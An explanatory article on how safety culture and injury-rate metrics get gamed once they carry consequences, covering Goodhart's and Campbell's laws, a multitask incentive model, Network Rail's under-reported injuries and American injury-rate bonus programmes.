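# Gaming of safety culture metrics once they are disclosed, rated or regulated

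## Safety culture measures and what happens when they carry consequences

Safety culture is the set of shared values and habits that decide how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with other goals, such as output, cost or speed. Nuclear plants, railways and hospitals try to measure it because serious accidents are too rare to show in time which organisations are growing careless. While managers keep such a measure to themselves, little depends on the result. Once somebody publishes it, grades it or writes it into law, the people it describes have a reason to improve their results. Some of them will game the indicator (a number or grade taken as a sign of something nobody can observe directly), which means improving it without improving what it stands for. The problem now reaches frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, as ratings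 and laws begin to cover how they handle safety internally.

### What the measures capture

An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in a 1986 review of the Chernobyl accident, as IAEA (1998) recounts. The group's later report, IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), offered a basis for judging a plant's culture in order to find improvements. There is no single agreed definition. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a page from Britain's rail safety body, lists several, including "the way we do things around here". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Culture Policy Statement* more exactly defines it as the values and behaviour that result when leaders and staff jointly commit to putting safety above competing goals.

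The competing goals make culture hard to measure. Culture becomes visible when a job is running late and somebody wants to stop it, but researchers rarely see that moment. They ask staff about it instead, which measures safety climate, meaning what staff say about safety at a given time. Bethune, Ball and colleagues (2023) concede in *How Safety Culture Surveys Influence the Quality and Safety of Healthcare Organisations* that culture surveys really measure the climate of a local workplace.

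The staff survey is the most familiar measure. One item in the survey that Bethune and colleagues used is "I would feel safe being treated here", which staff answer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The analysts convert each answer to a 0–100 scale, average the answers within a topic, and count a respondent as positive at 75 or above. Somebody who answers "agree slightly" to all seven safety climate items scores exactly 75 and counts as positive. If that person answers "neutral" on one item instead, the average drops to about 71 and the respondent counts as negative. Very small changes in mood or encouragement can therefore shift the headline percentage considerably.

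The hospital survey of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) has 42 items on 12 aspects of culture. *Multilevel psychometric properties of the AHRQ hospital survey on patient safety culture* (Sorra and Dyer, 2010) describes a further question that asks staff to grade their unit from A (excellent) to E (failing). The survey also asks how many safety events the respondent has reported in the past 12 months, from none to 21 or more, and this reporting count is a different kind of evidence. Organisations also keep their own counts of injuries and of near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. These counts are hard to interpret because a high number can reflect many hazards or a staff that reports freely.

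Interviews get closer to how people behave. An interviewer might ask, "When did you last stop a job because of a safety worry, and what happened next?" The answers are detailed, but they take time to collect (the 61 interviews by Bethune and colleagues ran from 25 to 110 minutes each) and are hard to turn into a ranking. Checklists of practices are cheap and easy to compare, but they are the furthest from values and habits. A typical item is "Does the board review a safety report at least once a year?", and a board can do so every year and still ignore the report. The organisation usually answers by attestation, a formal statement that it follows the practice, with no outside check.

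Safety culture survey scores have an uncertain link to harm even before anyone games them. Bethune and colleagues review studies in which better scores went with better care, and others in which only the scores or only the clinical outcomes improved.

### Private use, and three ways to raise the stakes

Their own study shows what a survey can achieve when its results carry few consequences. Fifteen health and care units in two English regions volunteered, ten of them general practices. Staff took the survey, trained outsiders discussed the results with the leaders and then with groups of staff, and the units repeated the survey 12 to 18 months later. The scores barely changed. In one hospital emergency department, the share of staff with a positive view of safety climate went from 36% to 31%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet interviewees there reported better incident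 reporting and said the figures had helped them persuade the hospital's executives to provide more staff. General practices did show gains on three of the seven topics, but the researchers advise caution because they ran so many statistical tests.

The units had volunteered and there was no comparison group, so the interviews are weak evidence that safety improved. One of the researchers' explanations for the flat scores is that staff in an improving workplace may come to expect more of it, and so rate it as harshly as before. This does no harm while the scores are private, but if they were public, honest ratings would make a unit that had improved look as if it had not.

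An indicator's stakes are the consequences attached to it, and they rise when the indicator is disclosed, rated or legally required. Disclosure is usually the mildest of the three. The organisation or somebody else publishes the result, and the consequences come from readers such as job applicants, customers, journalists and investors. With a rating, an outsider also turns the result into a grade or rank. If there are cut-offs between grades, a manager may value one point gained just below the line between B and A more than ten points gained elsewhere. A legal requirement obliges the organisation to measure, to publish or to reach a standard, with penalties if it does not. Regulators can also state expectations without making them legally binding. The NRC stresses that its policy statement on safety culture "is not a regulation" and leaves companies to work out how to apply it. The three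 uses can also combine, since a law that requires publication gives raters material.

The AHRQ survey gives a rough picture of how staff answer when the stakes are low. Hospitals sent their results to a shared database voluntarily, and researchers received the data with identities removed. Across 331 hospitals and 50,513 staff, Sorra and Dyer found no item on which 90% or more of respondents answered positively, so scores were not yet so high that good hospitals could no longer be told apart from bad ones. Hospitals also had considerable freedom over who answered. Response rates ran from 6% to 100%, and a little under a quarter of the hospitals surveyed only selected staff or departments. These choices mostly add noise when nothing is at stake, but a hospital whose grade depended on the result could use them to raise its score.

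### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England in the early 1970s. Research there had found a stable relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. Officials relied on it when they lifted direct controls on lending in 1971, but within a couple of years it had broken down. The experience led Goodhart to make a half-joking remark in a 1975 paper for an Australian conference, which the Reserve Bank of Australia lists as the first reference to Goodhart's law. Goodhart (2006) repeats the remark, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The better-known version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, came later and is blunter. Goodhart's own version concerns a link between two things, which for safety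 culture are the score and the values behind it.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar idea by studying social programmes, and took it further. In a 1970s paper, reprinted as Campbell (2011), he stated the law in two parts. The more a society relies on a number for its decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely the number is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The second part is more worrying for safety. A factory whose managers discourage injury reports ends up with both a false injury rate and workers who have learned to keep quiet about hazards.

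Campbell's best illustration of his law comes from Chicago, where officials took elaborate precautions in counting votes and very few in taking the census, yet people trusted the census and suspected the vote counts. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, while hardly anybody had used the census for political decisions until recently. On this account, how far to trust a number depends at least as much on what people stand to gain from it as on how carefully it is collected. Campbell admitted that the evidence for the law was "predominantly anecdotal".

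### Four ways the link can break

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four of the failures that the term "Goodhart's law" covers. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal G, can see only a metric M, and accepts whatever scores above some threshold.

*Regressional* Goodhart can occur without any bad behaviour. If M = G + noise, then picking the highest scores selects for good luck as well as good culture. Suppose true culture and random error each follow a bell curve and vary equally across a company's sites. A site that scores 20 points above average will then, on average, have a culture only 10 points above average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing basketball players on height alone, and treats it as the easiest variant to correct, since a statistician can shrink extreme scores towards the average. The harm depends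 on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors produce only a weak effect. When very large errors are common enough, relative to very large differences in the goal, the relationship between the measure and the goal turns negative among the top scorers. Something similar could happen in a safety ranking if most sites reported roughly honestly and a few inflated their scores enormously, because those few would fill the top places.

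In *extremal* Goodhart, selecting for extreme values of a measure leads to a range where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. Among ordinary sites, fewer recorded incidents may well mean fewer incidents. But a regulator who selects sites with no recorded incidents will find some excellent ones and also sites where nobody dares to report. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

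*Causal* Goodhart comes from the regulator's own intervention. Suppose that sites with frequent safety meetings tend to have good cultures, because committed leaders both hold meetings and listen to staff. If a regulator then orders every site to meet monthly, the number of meetings rises, but leaders are no more committed than before. Even if the regulator understood the original correlation perfectly, the number of meetings no longer indicates good culture, because the order has replaced the leaders' commitment as the reason for meeting.

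*Adversarial* Goodhart requires someone with different aims. A plant manager whose bonus depends on the survey score can send the survey only to contented departments, or tell staff that a poor result will lead to job losses. Manheim and Garrabrant put Campbell's law in this category, along with the "cobra effect", named after a supposed episode in colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. An adversary can also deliberately cause the other three failures. The distinction matters because better statistics will help with random noise but do very little to stop a manager from choosing who gets the survey.

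### How a reward draws effort away from what nobody measures

A measure can do damage even when every figure in it is true. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed how in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, which models an employer (the principal) who wants several things from a worker (the agent) but can measure only some of them. Their running example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. The scores cover basic skills, so the teacher has a reason to spend more time on those and less on curiosity and clear writing.

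In the simplest form of the model, the agent chooses *t*₁ hours on the measured task and *t*₂ hours on the unmeasured one, at a personal cost *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂), and receives a fixed wage plus a reward *a* for each measured hour. The agent works on the measured task until the marginal cost of another hour equals *a*, and on the unmeasured task until it equals zero. The unmeasured task still gets some hours because the model allows for people who like doing some good work without extra pay. How those hours change as *a* rises depends on whether an hour on one task raises or lowers the marginal cost of an hour on the other.

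A small invented example makes this concrete. A site manager spends *t*₁ hours a week on things a safety indicator counts, such as audits and scheduled meetings, and *t*₂ hours on things it does not, such as walking the floor and following up worries. Let safety be *t*₁ × *t*₂, so that neither kind of work is any use without the other. First suppose the two compete for attention, with

*C* = ½*t*₁² + ½*t*₂² + ½*t*₁*t*₂ − 9(*t*₁ + *t*₂).

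The two conditions are then *t*₁ + ½*t*₂ − 9 = *a* and *t*₂ + ½*t*₁ − 9 = 0. With no reward the manager gives each task 6 hours. A reward of 3 moves the split to 10 and 4. Now suppose instead that the tasks support each other, perhaps because an audit turns up problems that are then easy to follow up:

*C* = ½*t*₁² + ½*t*₂² − ½*t*₁*t*₂ − 3(*t*₁ + *t*₂).

| Reward *a* | Measured hours (both cases) | Unmeasured hours, tasks compete | Safety, tasks compete | Unmeasured hours, tasks support each other | Safety, tasks support each other |
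|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 36 | 6 | 36 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 40 | 8 | 80 |
| 6 | 14 | 2 | 28 | 10 | 140 |
| 9 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 216 |

The indicator rises from 6 to 18 in both cases, but safety rises to six times its starting level in one and falls to zero in the other. When the tasks compete, a mild reward raises safety from 36 to 40 before a stronger one reduces it, so the effect depends on how large the stakes are as well as whether there are any.

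Holmstrom and Milgrom model an agent who divides their attention between two tasks and finds an hour on either equally burdensome. Any reward for the measured task then leads the agent to put all their effort into it. They prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract pays a fixed wage and attaches no reward to the measure, even for an agent who does not mind risk. The proof assumes that the agent will do some decent work without a reward and divide it as the employer asks. That assumption suits a conscientious hospital ward better than a company that would do no unmeasured safety work under any arrangement. At such a company, there would be no unmeasured work for lower stakes to protect. The model is also about pay, whereas a published safety score affects reputation and contracts, but the same logic applies as long as managers experience those effects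 as a reward.

### What an organisation can do about its score

Diverted effort is one response among several. The table runs roughly from the most welcome to the least, with invented examples.

| Response | Example | Likely effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Managers fix the faults that staff named in the survey | Better |
| Narrow compliance | The site holds the required meeting and nobody raises anything | Little change |
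| Diverted effort | Supervisors drop floor visits to finish audits that count | Worse in whatever the indicator leaves out |
| Selection | Managers survey the departments they expect to score well | No change, and the weak departments drop out of sight |
| Coaching | Managers remind staff before the survey what a low score would cost | Staff learn to keep doubts to themselves |
| Reclassification | A clerk records an injury in a category that does not count | The organisation loses a warning |
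| Suppression | Supervisors press staff to leave out events that the rules say they should record | Hazards stay in place |
| Fraud | An executive attests to a practice that does not exist | Outsiders rely on a protection that is not there |

Campbell collected real examples of similar gaming in other fields. Police forces under pressure over crime figures under-reported crime by leaving complaints unrecorded, and reclassified offences as less serious ones. When employment offices rated staff by the number of people they placed in jobs, staff concentrated on the easiest cases. In an American school experiment that paid private contractors by pupils' test gains, the contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. They defended this by saying that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. Most people found this scandalous, but their defence shows that narrow compliance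 may differ little from cheating when a contract defines success as a number.

Every row of the table can produce the same rise in score, so nobody can tell from the score alone which row applies to an organisation. Several rows can apply at once, as when head office is fixing faults while a site manager alters the injury log to make it look better. A falling score is just as hard to interpret. If staff begin to trust their managers and report more near misses, the incident count rises even though the workplace is getting safer. Telling the rows apart requires a second source of evidence that the organisation has less reason or less ability to manipulate, such as hospital records to compare with an employer's injury log.

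### The case for disclosure

Keeping results private also carries risks. An organisation with a poor culture is the least likely to act on a private survey, and the units that Bethune and colleagues studied had all volunteered. Publication reaches organisations that would never volunteer, and it informs people who bear the risk without running the organisation, including patients, passengers, neighbours and staff. Staff in the emergency department in that study had presumably known for some time that it was short-staffed, but a consultant there credited the numbers with getting executives to provide more staff. Published figures could give people outside an organisation the same leverage, though a study of confidential debriefings cannot show that they would.

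Theory also gives some reasons for optimism. If the work that raises the score also makes the unmeasured work easier, stronger stakes improve both. Ordinary noise does not make a measure useless either. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the sites that pass the threshold still have a better culture, on average, than the rest, though the difference is smaller than their scores suggest. A regulator or job applicant who has only the score is better off using it than guessing.

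Campbell distrusted Chicago's vote counts, but the usual way to protect a vote from corruption is to guard the ballot boxes. The comparison supports publishing safety culture measures and paying for the checks they need once they carry consequences. It gives much less support to the cheaper arrangement, in which an organisation surveys its own staff or fills in its own checklist and reports the result without anyone outside examining how it was produced.

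## Network Rail's accident targets and the injuries that went unreported

Network Rail, which owns and maintains Britain's railway tracks, used to count its own injuries with very little outside checking. From 2004 it attached more and more consequences to the count. The recorded accident rate fell, and directors thought their safety programme was working. In 2010 the rail regulator questioned the figures, and the company asked the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB) to investigate. RSSB's *Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (2011) estimated that staff, managers and contractors had failed to report hundreds of injuries, mostly because they feared what would happen if they did.

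An injury rate measures harm rather than culture, but Network Rail used it to judge managers and contractors on safety. The pressure to keep the rate low changed how people behaved after an accident.

### The legal duty and the accident rate

The Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations (RIDDOR) require British employers to report certain work accidents to a regulator, which for railways was then the Office of Rail Regulation (ORR). Employers must report deaths and major injuries, such as amputations and most fractures. At the time, they also had to report any lesser injury that left a worker unable to do the full range of normal duties for more than three consecutive days, not counting the day of the accident. The rail industry calls these lost-time injuries, even when the worker misses no work. For example, a track worker who hurt their back on a Monday and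 answered phones in the depot through Friday had a reportable injury.

Network Rail built its Accident Frequency Rate on these reports:

accident rate = (deaths + major injuries + lost-time injuries in the past 12 months) ÷ hours worked × 100,000

A firm with ten lost-time injuries has the same rate as a firm of equal size with ten deaths. Lost-time injuries made up about three-quarters of the total in 2005/06. They are also the easiest of the three categories to dispute, so leaving some out was the simplest way to lower the rate.

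The rate is very unstable for small organisations. Network Rail set a target for each main contractor whose staff worked more than a million hours a year. At a million hours, each accident adds 0.1 to the rate, so a contractor of that size held to the company-wide 2010/11 target of 0.150 would have met it with one accident and missed it with two.

### Certificates, league tables and contracts

Network Rail introduced accident rate targets in 2004, the year it took track maintenance back from contractors. In 2006 it began awarding certificates to teams that went 100, 200 or 300 days without a reportable accident, and branded fleeces and mugs to those that went a full year. Notice boards listed each section manager's tally by name. In October 2007 Network Rail added league tables that ranked about 40 maintenance units on safety, and every four weeks the bottom ten had to explain themselves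 to the maintenance director.

The accident-free certificates gave units a reason not to report injuries, which outweighed the points they could gain by reporting them. In 2008/09 a unit lost 50 points for reporting a lost-time injury but could earn up to 80 by investigating it well. In 2009/10 a certificate for a full accident-free year earned 10 points for each member of the team, and RSSB calculates that an average unit of 430 staff would lose 4,300 points if one injury disqualified it. The lowest-scoring unit that year had 28,400 points in total.

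Network Rail later recalculated the 2009/10 table without the injury and certificate points. The units ranked first and last kept their places, but another fell from 29th to 38th, so its low injury count had kept it out of the bottom ten. Managers suspected each other of inflating other parts of the score. One unit had reportedly counted every discarded hypodermic needle in an area as a separate hazard removed.

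Contractors' accident rates affected their future work. In 2006 Network Rail suspended the construction company Carillion from bidding because of safety concerns that included its accident rate, and some contractors believed Carillion had suffered for reporting honestly. Four track renewal companies also shared a sum that reached £1 million in some years, split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% by their rank on a scorecard. The accident rate made up only 6% of the score, but one extra injury could move a company down a place and lose it perhaps £100,000.

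### A ratio that looked wrong

In April 2010 ORR asked Network Rail why it was reporting only about one lost-time injury for every major injury, when two or more would be normal. The expectation goes back to H.W. Heinrich, who proposed in the 1930s that 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury occur for each major injury. Later researchers found very different ratios, partly because they defined injuries differently, but minor injuries always outnumbered major ones. A broken leg is harder to hide than a strained back, so if recorded minor injuries fall while major ones do not, somebody may have stopped recording the minor ones.

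ORR had mentioned the falling ratio in its papers for 2007/08 and 2008/09 without asking for action, and nobody at Network Rail tracked it. Directors had a reasonable explanation for the drop in lost-time injuries. They had issued better gloves and banned the use of Stanley knives to strip cables, which should prevent small injuries more than serious ones.

Figures for the slightest injuries, which did not legally have to be reported, are evidence against that explanation. Between 2005/06 and 2009/10, lost-time injuries fell from about three to about one per major injury, while these slighter injuries rose from about 14 to 18 per major injury. Better gloves should have reduced small cuts as well. Only lost-time injuries had become much rarer, and managers could most easily move those into a category that did not count.

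### From a ratio to an estimate

RSSB turned the ratio into an estimate by assuming that the work really causes about three lost-time injuries for each major injury. If *M* is the number of major injuries on record, *L* the number of lost-time injuries on record and *r* the true ratio, then

missing reports = *rM* − *L*.

Applying this to Network Rail's corrected figures for the whole company gives the last column below.

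| Year | Major injuries (*M*) | Lost-time injuries (*L*) | *L* ÷ *M* | Missing if *r* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005/06 | 101 | 278 | 2.8 | 25 |
| 2006/07 | 91 | 230 | 2.5 | 43 |
| 2007/08 | 105 | 189 | 1.8 | 126 |
| 2008/09 | 130 | 198 | 1.5 | 192 |
| 2009/10 | 96 | 145 | 1.5 | 143 |
| Total | 523 | 1,040 | 2.0 | 529 |

At a ratio of 3 to 1, Network Rail should have recorded 1,569 lost-time injuries, so about 34% are missing. At 2.7 to 1, the ratio it recorded after re-explaining the rules in 2010, about 26% are missing (RSSB gives 27%).

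The under-reporting was concentrated in two of the company's functions. RSSB estimates that about 480 injuries went unreported over the five years in Infrastructure Projects, where contractors did most of the work, and about 112 in the last two years in Maintenance, which mostly used Network Rail's own staff. Together the two functions had recorded 854 injuries. RSSB rounds the number of unreported injuries to between 500 and 600, and the rate of under-reporting to between 37% and 42%, although 600 would be nearer 41%. The company-wide calculation gives fewer unreported injuries than these two functions alone because functions and years with ratios above 3 offset the rest.

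The estimate assumes that one ratio suits very different kinds of work and that the count of major injuries is complete. But when Network Rail rechecked its records, it found 75 major injuries missing from its internal safety reports. If others are still missing, the estimate is too low.

The choice of 3 matters even more. RSSB based it on Network Rail's own earlier and later records and on comparable industries, where the ratio was about 2 in construction and 3.4 in mining, quarrying and utilities. Those industries probably under-report too. But if the true ratio were 2, the company-wide shortfall would almost disappear, although Infrastructure Projects' ratio of 0.6 in 2009/10 would still look suspicious. A reader commenting on *Fear led to Network Rail RIDDOR irregularities* (2011), a report in the trade magazine SHP, said they had seen a ratio of 8 on the West Coast line under a manager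 who did not punish contractors for reporting. At that ratio, three-quarters of the company's lost-time injuries would be missing.

Critics of the company gave much higher figures. Railnews' *Network Rail under fire over 'lost' accidents* (2010) reports that Lord Berkeley, one of Network Rail's members, put the shortfall at some 2,500 minor injuries in 2009/10 alone. That implies about 28 minor injuries for each major one, so he may have used Heinrich's ratio, which covers many injuries that nobody had to report. Network Rail searched five years of records and found only 76 more lost-time injuries, but said many records held too little detail and it could no longer follow up with the people involved. The ratio is good evidence that many reports were missing, but the figure of 500 to 600 is much less certain.

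### How injuries dropped out of the figures

To find out why, the reviewers held 81 interviews, 54 of them with managers or directors and only 14 with front-line workers. They also opened a confidential line, which drew 40 contacts. Of the 36 people who gave information, 31 believed that injuries were going unreported. RSSB concedes that this was not a representative sample, and people with a grievance were more likely to call. But some line managers had deliberately kept the notice about the confidential line from their staff.

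Some of the missing reports were honest mistakes. The accident form recorded how many days a worker had lost, and the database marked an injury as reportable only if the number was more than three, so it never marked injuries that put people on light duties. RSSB nevertheless concluded that most of the under-reporting was deliberate.

The figures are not enough to confirm that. In the six four-week periods after Network Rail re-explained the rules, staff logged 801 minor injuries, slightly fewer than the 835 a year earlier, but classified 82 as reportable, up from 32. The extra reports therefore came mostly from injuries of a kind that staff were already logging. This suggests a good deal of reclassification, which managers can do knowingly or out of ignorance. The figures for both years leave out injuries that nobody logged.

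Front-line staff gave several reasons for not reporting accidents. The company was reorganising and cutting jobs, and people feared that a report would mark them out for redundancy, poor shifts or less overtime. Many also believed that time off after an accident counted against them under the attendance policy, which could lead to dismissal after repeated absences. Managers could choose to ignore absences caused by accidents, but staff did not know this. An injured worker could struggle through a shift with help from colleagues, or say nothing if rest days were coming up.

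Section managers had to travel to London to see the maintenance director after each reportable accident. Many expected a reprimand, although the meetings were group discussions about safety. Staff noticed that senior managers' first question after an accident changed from "How's the guy?" to "How long is he likely to have off?"

Conditions were worse for contractors' workers, many of whom had zero-hours contracts, which guarantee no work. After an accident, a contractor might test everyone nearby for drugs and alcohol and send them home without pay for up to ten days while it waited for the results, so reporting could cost a whole gang its wages. Some contractors had an unwritten policy of not reporting. Others paid injured workers to return on light duties, and some moved working hours between projects to make the accident rate look lower.

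### The dispute over bonuses

The Unite union blamed the under-reporting on both bonuses and league tables. Seven directors had received £2.36 million in bonuses, according to SHP's *rail bosses rewarded despite safety reporting concerns*, and Unite wanted the company to recover part of the money. Network Rail (2011) replied that the review had found "no link" between under-reporting and executive bonuses.

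RSSB had been more careful. It concluded that bonuses were indirectly linked to the under-reporting, but did not believe they had been a significant cause. Unlike some American employers, Network Rail did not pay cash directly for a low injury count. Directors' bonuses depended mainly on punctuality, costs, the condition of the railway and passenger satisfaction, but a pay committee could adjust them for safety. In 2009/10 the committee cut them by a fifth, largely because three workers had died. RSSB reasoned that including the missing injuries would not have changed this decision, since they would have raised a severity-weighted measure of injuries by only about 5.5%.

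That argument is fairly convincing for directors, although their annual report had praised a 30% fall in the accident rate that later proved inaccurate. It is weaker for managers further down. Maintenance unit managers' league table scores counted towards their performance ratings, which affected their bonuses. One contractor told the reviewers that a single reportable accident cut the company bonus by 10–15%, but the reviewers could not examine contractors' schemes in general. RSSB also agreed with Unite that league tables had probably encouraged under-reporting. Since the tables affected managers' pay, it is hard to rule out bonuses as a contributing cause.

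### Targets, culture or both

RSSB concluded that targets and Network Rail's culture had together caused the under-reporting, and that any target can work in an organisation mature enough to learn from missing it. The ratio of recorded lost-time injuries to major injuries allows a partial test.

| Period | Maintenance | Infrastructure Projects | What Network Rail did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005/06 | 3.3 | 1.2 | Already judged contractors by accident rate |
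| 2006/07 | 3.6 | 1.3 | Suspended Carillion and started certificates (both in 2006) |
| 2007/08 | 2.9 | 0.7 | Started maintenance league tables in October 2007 |
| 2008/09 | 2.3 | 0.8 | Ran the first full year of league tables |
| 2009/10 | 1.5 | 0.6 | Tied certificate points to team size |
| Mid to late 2010 | 2.9 | 2.5 | Re-explained the rules and took injuries out of the league table |

Maintenance had accident rate targets from 2004, but its ratio stayed near 3 until after the league tables were introduced. Its managers told the reviewers they had paid little attention to the targets. Infrastructure Projects, where contractors could lose work over their accident rates, already had a low ratio in 2005/06. Targets alone did not produce under-reporting in maintenance, which supports RSSB's view, but those targets also carried few consequences. The pattern fits the simpler explanation that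 under-reporting grew once the consequences of a high accident rate were serious enough.

The recovery also suggests that culture was not the main cause, because the ratio rose within months, before Network Rail could have done much about fear and distrust. By then the regulator was watching, managers had clearer instructions and the league table no longer penalised injuries. These changes came so close together that nobody can say how much each contributed to the rise.

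Local culture seems to explain some of the variation. After the new briefing, reportable injuries rose from 4 to 29 between comparable periods in one region but only from 10 to 14 in another, although both had worked under the same league table. The numbers are small, but some contractors also told the reviewers that they had kept an open reporting culture under the same pressure.

RSSB's claim is difficult to disprove, because anyone can blame a failed target on an immature culture. RSSB also says that the targets helped to create the fear, which makes them partly responsible for the culture. A survey did not reliably reveal that fear. A cross-section of staff had answered a safety culture questionnaire positively, but Network Rail still decided that its culture needed work.

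### Remedies and later audits

Network Rail rebuilt the 2010/11 league table around ten positive safety actions. RSSB recommended that the company go further and stop using injury rates as targets or linking them to bonuses or personal objectives, while continuing to monitor them. It also called for independent audits of the data. It suggested watching the severity ratio for signs of missing reports, but warned against treating 3 to 1 as a rigid indicator because risks differ between kinds of work. Other industries could adapt this check.

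The engineering firm Arup audited Network Rail's safety figures each year, giving a letter for the reliability of the process and a number for accuracy. Its *2010/11 Q3 Data Assurance Report* (Armstrong, Dargue and Hainey, 2011) lowered the accident rate's grade from B2 to B3 because of the reporting failures. *AO/022 Data assurance 2011-2012, Q3 Safety Risk Report* (Arup, 2012) restored the B2 a year later. By then Network Rail had abolished the bonus links and kept an accident target only at the highest level, where the government required one. It also reviewed its severity ratios regularly and had just begun to check its records against the regulator's.

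The auditors found 4.5 lost-time injuries for each major injury in maintenance, up from 0.95 two years earlier. In Infrastructure Projects the ratio had risen only from 0.45 to 1.6. The auditors expected a ratio of 2 there, as in construction. RSSB's ratio of 3 may therefore have been too low for maintenance and too high for projects. A ratio of 2 would reduce the estimate of 480 unreported injuries in projects to roughly 250.

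Arup visited two small firms that supplied self-employed track workers, and neither had heard of Network Rail's drive to improve near-miss reporting. Arup's auditors saw no direct evidence of hidden injuries at either firm, but thought that workers with such insecure jobs would shrug off most minor accidents.

Larger contractors had good systems of their own by 2013, but their records did not always match the regulator's. Arup's *Review of Safety Data, 2012-13* (2013) compared six contractors' records with the reports ORR had received through its website. Four matched, but Carillion had recorded 13 reportable accidents and Babcock 9, while ORR had only 3 for each. Both companies had recorded the accidents as reported to the authorities, so concealment is a less likely explanation. Some reports had gone to a different regulator, and ORR's website issued no receipts that could have confirmed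 whether the others were sent. Contractors and Network Rail still had no routine way of checking their records against each other.

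## Injury-rate bonuses in American workplaces

Injuries at Network Rail went unreported even though the company did not pay cash directly for a low count. Many American employers do reward low counts, with anything from a team lunch to a contract bonus worth millions of dollars. Researchers have rarely managed to measure how these rewards affect injury counts, and the most detailed evidence comes from a criminal trial.

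### The injury rate and the people who use it

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, requires most employers with more than ten staff to keep a log of work-related injuries and illnesses. A case is recordable if it leads to days off, restricted work, a transfer to another job, loss of consciousness or medical treatment beyond first aid. The usual summary is

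recordable rate = recordable injuries and illnesses ÷ hours worked × 200,000

A hundred full-time staff work about 200,000 hours in a year, so a rate of 3 means three cases per 100 full-time workers. Like Network Rail's rate, it fluctuates more at small sites. At a site with 50 full-time workers, one extra case raises the rate by 2.

Employers have some influence over which injuries enter the rate, because it includes injuries given medical treatment but not those given only first aid. Closing a cut with adhesive strips is first aid and stitching it is medical treatment, so a decision in the site clinic can determine whether the cut is counted. A manager can also dispute whether an injury happened at work.

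According to the Government Accountability Office's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), OSHA uses employers' injury figures to choose which workplaces to inspect, and many insurers use them to set premiums. OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs exempt sites from routine inspections if they have exemplary safety systems and relatively low injury rates.

Customers also look at injury rates. GAO estimated that 31% of American manufacturers did contract work in 2010, and that customers had asked roughly a third of these for their injury rates before signing. Among the manufacturers whose customers asked, 38% rewarded staff for low injury rates, compared with 13% of the others. Customers' demands may well be putting pressure on workers. But large manufacturers were also much more likely to offer such rewards, so if customers mostly question large suppliers, size could explain part of the gap.

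### Paying for low rates and paying for safe behaviour

A rate-based programme rewards workers or managers for few or no reported injuries, for example by paying each person $100 after a year with none, so reporting an injury can lose them the reward. A behaviour-based programme rewards actions such as pointing out a hazard or wearing protective gear, whether or not anyone reports an injury.

Team prizes give workers a stronger reason not to report injuries than individual prizes do. Suppose each member of a ten-person crew will receive $100 if nobody reports an injury this year. A worker who reports a sprained wrist in December loses $100, costs nine colleagues $100 each, and then has to keep working with them. Experts told GAO that workers were least likely to report an injury when it was minor or easy to hide, the reward was large, and their colleagues would lose it too.

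To find out how common these programmes were, GAO sent a questionnaire to a random sample of 1,000 manufacturing sites from a list of 26,552 with at least 11 workers. It received 663 responses, a weighted response rate of 62%. It also telephoned 19 sites that had not replied and found no significant differences from respondents on three questions, although 19 sites are too few to rule out a moderate bias.

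GAO estimated that 25% of manufacturers had an incentive programme, with a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 30%. About 22% had a rate-based programme and 14% a behaviour-based one. Incentive programmes and demerit systems, which discipline workers for unsafe behaviour, were both far more common at larger sites.

| Workers at the site | Rate-based programme | Behaviour-based programme | Demerit system |
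|---|---|---|---|
| 11–49 | 13% | 7% | 59% |
| 50–249 | 37% | 22% | 85% |
| 250 or more | 45% | 40% | 89% |

The estimates imply that about 10% of manufacturers had both kinds of programme. Roughly three-quarters of those that paid for safe behaviour therefore also paid for low injury rates. Hardly any manufacturer had only a rate-based programme, since most also had a demerit system or tested workers for drugs and alcohol after an accident. This makes the effect of the bonus difficult to isolate.

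Most of the prizes were probably modest. Among manufacturers with rate-based programmes, 57% offered meals, 53% money and 41% other rewards such as gift cards. But nearly three-quarters rewarded staff for having no reported injuries, so the first report would lose them the reward.

### Thin evidence on reporting

GAO also screened more than 600 research abstracts from 2001 to 2011 and kept 26 sound studies of workplace safety. Six evaluated incentive programmes, and only two of those examined whether workers reported their injuries. Jean Geiger Brown and colleagues (2005) surveyed nurses in two states and found that rate-based programmes made no difference to reporting. Kristy Lauver and Scott Lester (2007) found no effect from behaviour-based programmes. Both studies relied on workers' perceptions of reporting, which can differ from actual reporting.

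Three other studies found that injury rates fell. Two of these did not separate rate-based programmes from behaviour-based ones, and the third, by Jimmie Hinze (2002), found a reduction only with behaviour-based programmes. The remaining study, of pizza delivery drivers, was inconclusive. A fall in the recorded rate is weak evidence that fewer injuries occurred, since hiding injuries also lowers it.

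The case against rate-based bonuses rested mostly on the obvious incentive they create not to report injuries, and on GAO's interviews with more than 50 experts and industry officials, several of whom thought such bonuses could discourage reporting. Some also said better research was scarce because finding unreported injuries requires workers' medical records, which researchers can seldom get.

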